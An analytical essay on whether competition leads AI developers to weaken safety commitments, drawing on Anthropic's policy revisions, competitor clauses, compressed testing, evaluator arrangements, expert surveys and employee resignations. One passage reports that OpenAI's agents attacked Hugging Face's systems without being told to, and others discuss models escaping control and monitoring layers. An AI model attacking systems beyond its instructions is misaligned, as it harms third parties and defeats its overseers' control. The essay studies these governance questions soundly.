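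This objection applies less to some of the evidence. Boeing called the slow response in the simulator catastrophic before any plane had crashed, and it signed the contract with Southwest almost seven years before the first accident. By contrast, Knight's 97 emails seem like obvious warnings mainly because we know what followed. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

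Selection bias is harder to correct. Investigators study launches that went wrong, so they miss the hurried launches that went well. The table shows two made-up industries, each with 1,000 launches of automated systems.

| | Hurrying makes no difference | Hurrying quadruples the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried launches | 800 | 500 |
| Unhurried launches | 200 | 500 |
| Failure rate when hurried | 1% | 1.6% |
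| Failure rate when unhurried | 1% | 0.4% |
| Failures after hurried launches | 8 | 8 |
| Failures after unhurried launches | 2 | 2 |

Investigators in both industries would find that companies had hurried in eight out of ten failures. To tell the industries apart, they would have to count how many successful launches were also hurried. More inquiries into failures wouldn't help, however thorough they were.

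Looking only at companies that faced inquiries can also hide the effects of competition. No one investigates a company that weakens its checks and gets lucky, or a careful company that loses its customers to a faster rival. Harm spread over many people, such as thousands of wrong loan refusals, is less likely to prompt an investigation than a plane crash or a loss of $460 million in one morning.

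Comparing companies under similar pressure would help show how much competition contributed to these failures. Airbus also put new engines on an old design while competing with Boeing, without a comparable pair of crashes, so rivalry alone doesn't explain what happened to the 737 MAX. But Airbus had moved first, and its plane did not need MCAS. Opendoor faced the same housing market as Zillow and kept buying homes after Zillow stopped. In Knight's case, the SEC could have asked other brokers preparing for August 1 whether a second technician had checked their servers. If most had no such check, bad luck as well as carelessness contributed to Knight's failure.

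## What AI developers promised and what they did

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish some of the precautions they plan to take. Their safety policies describe how they will decide whether a model is safe to release to people and businesses that will rely on it for decisions. Each version is dated, so anyone can check whether a company later weakened a promise, but it is harder to find out whether the company kept it.

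### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

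The promise seems to have changed what Anthropic did at least once. Its ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters.

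But the promise had an exception from the start. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, have traced its history. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

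A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards in view of what rivals do. Anthropic put its clause in a footnote, which weakened the wording 16 months before the change that attracted most attention. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say that many people took the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

### What replaced it

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the general promise to pause and separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It moved stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, to its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

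Anthropic gives competition as its reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had forced it to.

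An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise. It covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
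- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could double the speed of AI progress. In the second situation, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the obligation. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Anthropic promises most when it is far ahead, as the leader does in that model.

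Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals were careless. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund point out, it starts lower and goes higher only if rivals do or it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic had good information about its rivals. When it is unsure what they are doing, the old rule favours keeping the safeguards and the new one favours going ahead.

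Later versions changed less. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so, which allows a pause without requiring one.

### What Anthropic offered in exchange

Version 3.0 added three things to the policy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

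The Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released. Williams and Freund consider this an improvement because a model can be dangerous before its public release. They knew of no other frontier developer that explained such decisions in a structured way. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by comparing itself with riskier rivals, it has to analyse the comparison in the report and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

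Williams and Freund also argue that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If a model reached a threshold, the company might have had to add very expensive safeguards or pause, so managers had a motive to conclude that no model had reached it. Williams and Freund viewed the new policy rather negatively at first but came to see it more positively, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

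Events later in 2026 give this argument some support. In November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic says it based this conclusion on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A company looking for excuses could have waited for firmer evidence.

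Admitting that it had reached this danger also committed Anthropic to much less than it would have a year earlier. Under the 2025 policy, a model at this level would have needed security against theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke the policy's footnote if it wasn't ready. Under the new policy, it has to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, and have its Risk Reports reviewed. Anthropic might not have had to pause yet even under the old rules, because it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. But it replaced the requirement less than nine months before announcing that it had reached this danger.

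The outside reviews have so far been substantive. The evaluation group METR read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose whether anything had been removed and whether any findings depended on it.

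Anthropic also met one of its roadmap goals almost three months early, in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to build an internal method for getting around its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outside hackers it pays to try. In February, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, which is a general weakness of the roadmap.

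One later change reduced scrutiny inside the company. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised the full Risk Report to all staff with regular security clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised the full report to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other changes increased scrutiny. The Trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must disclose where it has removed text from a public report.

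### Competitor clauses at other companies

Anthropic and other developers tied their safeguards to those of rivals. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety policies did so explicitly or implicitly in October 2025. The table compares the clearest clauses they quote.

| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the developer may do | Main conditions |
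|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards for that danger | Confirm the facts, don't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, stay safer than the rival |
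| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Offer a similarly capable model with weaker security | Adjust its recommended level of security | None as specific as OpenAI's |

The first versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies had none of these clauses. Both companies added theirs in the first half of 2025. Google DeepMind later removed its broadest sentence, which had said that adopting its safeguards might depend on whether others did the same. The company still says that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry applies them.

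OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. It requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival it is responding to, so two companies with the same clause couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But the least careful developer would still determine how far both could lower them, and OpenAI itself decides whether the rival is less safe.

The case for clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them is strongest for safeguards against theft. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, spending heavily to keep thieves from copying another protects nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI extend this reasoning to other risks, arguing that stricter safeguards do little good once a rival has released a similar model without them.

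Williams and colleagues explain why matching a rival's weaker safeguards can raise the total risk. A developer first has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Companies struggle to measure capability and safeguards even for their own models, and a rival may keep some of its safeguards secret. A developer under pressure also has a motive to see the rival as more careless than it is.

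Many harms grow with the number of users. Suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each, and bad medical advice seriously harms two users per million with safeguards and ten per million without them. If both companies keep their safeguards, 400 people are seriously harmed. If one company drops them, the total rises to 1,200, and if the other then does the same, it rises to 2,000. Each company's decision adds 800 people to the total, even though the second company only copied its rival.

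For deliberate misuse, it matters whether criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three. A would-be terrorist may never have heard of the rival's model, or may get further by using two models with different strengths. For loss of control, if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, and several escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

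Small concessions can also compound. If six developers in turn each accept a 5% increase in the total risk, that risk ends up 34% higher, though each could call its own decision minor. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it fly less safely by pointing out that a competitor had more crashes. Courts may also reject this kind of argument, because a company that drops a safeguard has already shown that it knew about the danger.

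Williams and colleagues studied what the clauses permit and don't report that any developer had used one. The clauses are therefore better evidence of how companies expect to respond to competition than of how they have responded. Customers who value safety could also discourage a company from using its clause.

### Scores for keeping promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report on their limits. Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight of these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

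These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that protects its models well but tells nobody gets a zero, even though secrecy about security can be sensible. The study also doesn't compare companies under more and less competitive pressure. OpenAI's first place counts against a simple claim that the companies competing hardest neglect their promises most, though a large, closely watched company may also be better at publishing documents.

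The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Between the July and December 2025 editions, Anthropic stayed at C+, OpenAI rose from C to C+, and Google DeepMind rose from C− to C. No company got more than a D in either edition for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control. The leading companies' grades didn't fall during six months of intense competition, although they were low to begin with. The institute bases its grades on published information and its experts' judgement, and it changes its indicators between editions.

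### Reports of shorter tests

Testing is the closest equivalent to the lender's employee reviews, which the lender can shorten from half an hour to 30 seconds without breaking a promise. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

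In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One of them told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter tests. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

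Both explanations could be true. A program can ask a model a million questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a week in 2023. But automated tests mainly find problems that someone thought to look for, and presumably no one was looking for the ability that took two months to discover. OpenAI has not published how many serious problems each week of testing finds, which an outsider would need to know to weigh the two explanations.

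### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI treated the model as its first to reach the policy's "high" level of danger for cyberattacks. The Midas Project said the policy therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

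OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to Fortune, the company argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not seem to have this ability. It conceded that its policy was worded ambiguously and said it would clarify it. Critics answered that a company shouldn't start calling a promise ambiguous when it becomes inconvenient to keep.

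The dispute matters more than earlier ones because a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vaguer promises.

The evidence that competition influenced the release is circumstantial. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released a new Claude model for similar work, so timing probably mattered to both. That doesn't show that OpenAI would have added the disputed safeguards without a rival. If OpenAI's reading of the policy is correct, it had not promised to add them.

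### Releases that companies delayed

Developers have also held models back. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared setting off a race, according to a 2024 article in Time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more time for safety tests because it could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. It released the model about a month later.

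On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy did not require the pause. Two days later, the company still listed version 3.4 of the policy, with its weaker wording, as current.

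In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, but in November it paused anyway. A researcher who looked only at the wording of its policies would have missed the pause. The pause is narrower than the old promise, which also covered training. It is too recent to show whether Anthropic will keep to it when a rival releases a stronger model. If Anthropic does, this will be some of the best evidence that a developer under heavy competitive pressure can put safety first.

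Anthropic says competition can itself encourage responsible practices, an effect Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such refusals, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that staying ahead in order to influence others speeds up the whole field.

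### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much of the access its employees have. Their spread may be an example of the Race to the Top. Amodei proposed them for the whole industry in a September 2026 essay, and Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for other companies. On October 15, it announced that it had given six METR staff this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its statement *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

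OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did, so a group that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic's policy is meant to limit this for reviewers of its Risk Reports by excluding organizations that have a financial interest in the company, or whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar firms. An evaluator that works for two rivals also has less to lose from offending one of them.

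OpenAI may have copied Anthropic to compete for staff and public trust. But both announcements came within two months of an agreement at the White House that called for companies to accept outside evaluation, so politics may explain the timing just as well.

### What the White House accord requires

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

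1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

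The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

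The accord is voluntary, but it addresses a weakness of promises that each company makes alone. Several close rivals have accepted the same obligations, so none of them should lose much by paying for an audit. In the earlier example of two lenders, though, each earned more by dropping its reviews whatever the other did, and only an expected penalty changed that. The accord imposes no fine on a company that skips its audits, although the company risks embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it deceived the public.

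The four layers also concern how companies check their models. Unlike Anthropic's original promise, they don't set a level of danger at which a company has to withhold a model. A company could therefore set up all four, learn from its auditor that a model is dangerous, and still release it after the board committee has discussed the problem.

The audits could still matter because of Anthropic's appendix on competitors. Anthropic promises to match its rivals' safeguards, and to delay until it does, only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case for safety. It may never have that evidence without outside audits. However, Chinese developers did not sign the accord, and if even one of them could not make a good case for safety, Anthropic would be released from its promise.

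### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic's decision to replace its promise to pause is the clearest case of a developer weakening a written commitment and citing rivals as the reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time in February 2026 that promises by one company alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But a company may prefer to blame its rivals, so this explanation needs to be checked against other possible explanations.

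One check is to ask which of its reasons would also apply to a developer without rivals.

| Change in 2026 | Anthropic's main reason | Would it apply without rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for the industry replaced the promise to pause | Careless developers would overtake a company that paused | No |
| Safety arguments replaced lists of required safeguards for future models | Fixed lists were too rigid | Yes |
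| Anthropic redefined the threshold for automated research | It was hard to put into practice | Yes |
| Fewer employees receive the complete Risk Report | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company | Partly, since some secrets are valuable mainly to rivals |

In a statement on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that its capability thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended.

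Under Anthropic's February 2026 definition, a model reached the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version requires actual or expected progress to be twice as fast as it would otherwise be, and twice as fast as in any long period before AI contributed much to the research. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine, a year at double speed has to multiply it by 81.

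The July version also makes the threshold harder to reach by clarifying that it isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other things slow it down by as much. Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the new threshold, so even if the revision was meant to avoid the threshold's requirements, it didn't do so for long.

A monopolist would have had the same difficulties with measurement. Those difficulties explain why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds, but not why it dropped the promise to pause, since it could have treated every doubtful case as dangerous. It treated Claude Opus 4 that way in May 2025, when the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic took ambiguity as a reason to change the policy only once caution could become very expensive, and a pause is expensive in large part because of competition.

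Anthropic's 2023 promise may have been unrealistic. The company says it expected from the beginning that one company would find some later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. It cites a report by the research organization RAND for the finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". If so, Anthropic based its promise on a forecast that turned out wrong. Without rivals, it could at least have given up its income and paused until the security existed, but its investors might not have let it.

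Anthropic released version 3.0 during a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum the same week, so some observers suspected that Anthropic had weakened its policy to please the government.

This seems unlikely to be the main reason. The restrictions in dispute were not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic refused to give them up, even though the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. At least one goal in the roadmap that accompanied the new policy is dated February 19, five days before the policy came out, so the work was well under way before the ultimatum. The dispute had begun earlier, though, and it may have made Anthropic's managers less willing to promise a costly pause.

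**The absence of a law.** Anthropic also blames an "anti-regulatory political climate". Trump repealed many of his predecessor's AI rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025. When he ordered reviews of frontier models in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien 2026, Associated Press).

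Competition and weak regulation are hard to separate here because each matters more when the other is present. A law that made every developer pause at the same threshold would remove most of the disadvantage of pausing. A developer without rivals wouldn't need such a law to keep its promise to pause, though it might not make the promise without one.

Williams and Freund conclude from this that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for strong rules. Its record is mixed. A draft bill that it circulated in Congress became public in October 2026, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic said it would revise the bill. In November, Amodei proposed a law with required risk assessments, outside testing and limits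 on speed. If Congress passed rules like these and Anthropic still did not restore its promise to pause, its argument about competitors would look much weaker.

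## What insiders and experts say

Managers know whether they shortened a test because of a rival, while outsiders have to infer it from dates and documents. Surveys, interviews and public statements may therefore reveal motives that a company's published policies don't.

A statement is weaker evidence the more often people would make it even if it were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that competition made a company cut its testing. If it did, the company would blame its rivals nine times in ten. If it didn't, the company would still blame them eight times in ten, because that sounds better than admitting it wanted to save money. The company's statement therefore raises the outsider's estimate only to 53%. Now suppose an employee would lose money or a job by saying that competition caused the cut, so three in ten employees would say it if it were true and one in twenty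 if it were false. The employee's statement would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

### A survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years.

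One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", an AI race between developers or states. It tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before, and 7% if they took practical, affordable precautions. For the other two risks, the estimates fell from about 21% to 12%, a smaller proportional drop. Experts may therefore think policy can do a lot about races, but each had to imagine what the precautions would be.

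Experts in the survey judged how bad the consequences of competitive dynamics would be. Their answers can't show that competition makes developers less careful, because the survey's definition of competitive dynamics already included "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The definition also covered governments, so some experts may have been thinking of the United States and China rather than companies.

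Experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was, which an average can hide. If five experts say 2% and one says 90%, their average is also about 17%. The experts who rated a risk's severity had said it was in their field, and they may worry about it more than other experts do. When everyone could choose three top concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record.

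The experts agreed more about who would suffer. They rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers as moderately to highly vulnerable. They held developers and governments mainly responsible for prevention. If they are right, much of the potential harm is an externality.

### What staff name as the obstacle

Two interview studies asked people who worked on AI ethics inside companies what got in their way. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues found that staff struggled with a lack of accountability and with incentives that didn't reward their work, and that companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found that product launches took priority, that ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics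 companies used to set goals, and that frequent reorganizations broke up working relationships.

Rivals do not appear in either study's main findings. Both studies are dated, since they appeared before frontier developers had published safety policies, but they point to a general difficulty with interviewing staff. An ethics specialist sees the launch date but may not know why managers chose it. The managers may have wanted to beat a competitor, or to finish before the end of the financial year, which a firm with no competitors might also want.

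For a more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed AI researchers instead of ethics staff. They invited 182 people and spoke to the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four used to work at one. The interviewers asked whether companies would release a model that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep it for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances.

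Researchers cited competition as a reason both to withhold the model and to release it. In 12 interviews, they said a company would withhold it to avoid helping its rivals. In ten, they said the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release it. "Holding a model back is expensive," said a startup founder, who pointed out that developers have to keep raising money.

Either outcome could reduce safety. A company that releases a model to please investors may rush its tests, while outsiders can't easily examine a model that a company keeps to itself. However, these answers are mostly predictions about what companies will do, and some came from people who had never worked at a frontier developer. They are weaker evidence of motive than accounts from people who helped make the decisions.

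### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI could speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

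*Pacing the Frontier*, by the programmer akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the signatory list from that day, with 1,134 named or anonymous entries. They include 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. By August 2, the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Some signatories added comments about safety work. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen the pace of AI put pressure on companies "to cut corners on safety", although he didn't think progress was dangerous yet. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seemed to make all the companies minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Neither gave an example of a skipped test.

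Most employees probably risked little by signing the letter. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it too, and thezvi quotes a statement in which OpenAI supported the effort. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", so no company had to slow down by agreeing with them. Almost a quarter of the original signatories stayed anonymous, and some of them may have feared consequences or disliked publicity.

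The letter is good evidence that many employees believe competition keeps their companies from slowing down. We can't infer from it what share of employees believe this, because people who disagreed had no reason to respond. It is weaker evidence that companies have reduced their testing, because a developer could in principle race without testing less.

### Two resignations

Six weeks after signing the letter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. On his account, competition explains Anthropic's behaviour better than OpenAI's.

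Coxon gave up Anthropic shares to say this. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before his first shares were due. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from criticism of a rival. But he also criticized OpenAI and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would hurt both companies.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. This admission weakens his own case, so it deserves more weight than his general warning. But it covers only four months, and someone who trains models may not see how thoroughly colleagues test them. He added that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead.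 If so, part of the pressure came from what people at Anthropic imagined their rivals would do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Even as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. His statement is evidence about the state of the research, but it does not necessarily show an effect of competition, because a company without competitors might not have had a plan either.

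David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches there, so he worked more closely with launch deadlines than Coxon did. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that the company's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

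Robinson's complaint resembles what ethics staff told Ali and colleagues several years earlier. Robinson blamed the culture, and repeated this view to NPR in Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Rivalry may have helped create that culture. But OpenAI could also prefer to release products early because it learns from how people use them, a reason it would have even without rivals.

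People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Suppose two companies each have 2,000 employees. At the first, 40 think managers neglect safety, and one in ten of them resigns publicly. At the second, 1,000 think so, but only one in 250 resigns publicly, because most would lose valuable shares. The public hears of four resignations from each company. Reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information might also make their colleagues more cautious about speaking, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

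Staff who remain are also a self-selected sample, because people who find the risks unacceptable are more likely to leave or never apply, and those who stay have a motive to believe that their work does more good than harm. An anonymous survey of everyone at a developer, with questions about specific tests and deadlines, would be more informative than either group's public statements.

### Executives who ask for common rules

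Coxon's resignation was still in the news when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. He proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and speed, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei within hours.

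Amodei gave two reasons for the timing. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic's position has changed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic now leads the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has more to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position.

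Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves instead of the public. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation. Trent describes the slowdown as a moat, a barrier that keeps competitors out. Even a sensible rule can keep competitors out. If outside evaluation costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million.

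The support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis is evidence against the idea that the plan serves only Anthropic, since its closest rivals would have little reason to help it stay ahead. The plan could still be unfair to newcomers, who would compete with all of these companies. Some of Anthropic's other requests would help it more directly. Willison reports that the company wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic says it has never asked for a ban on models that anyone can download.

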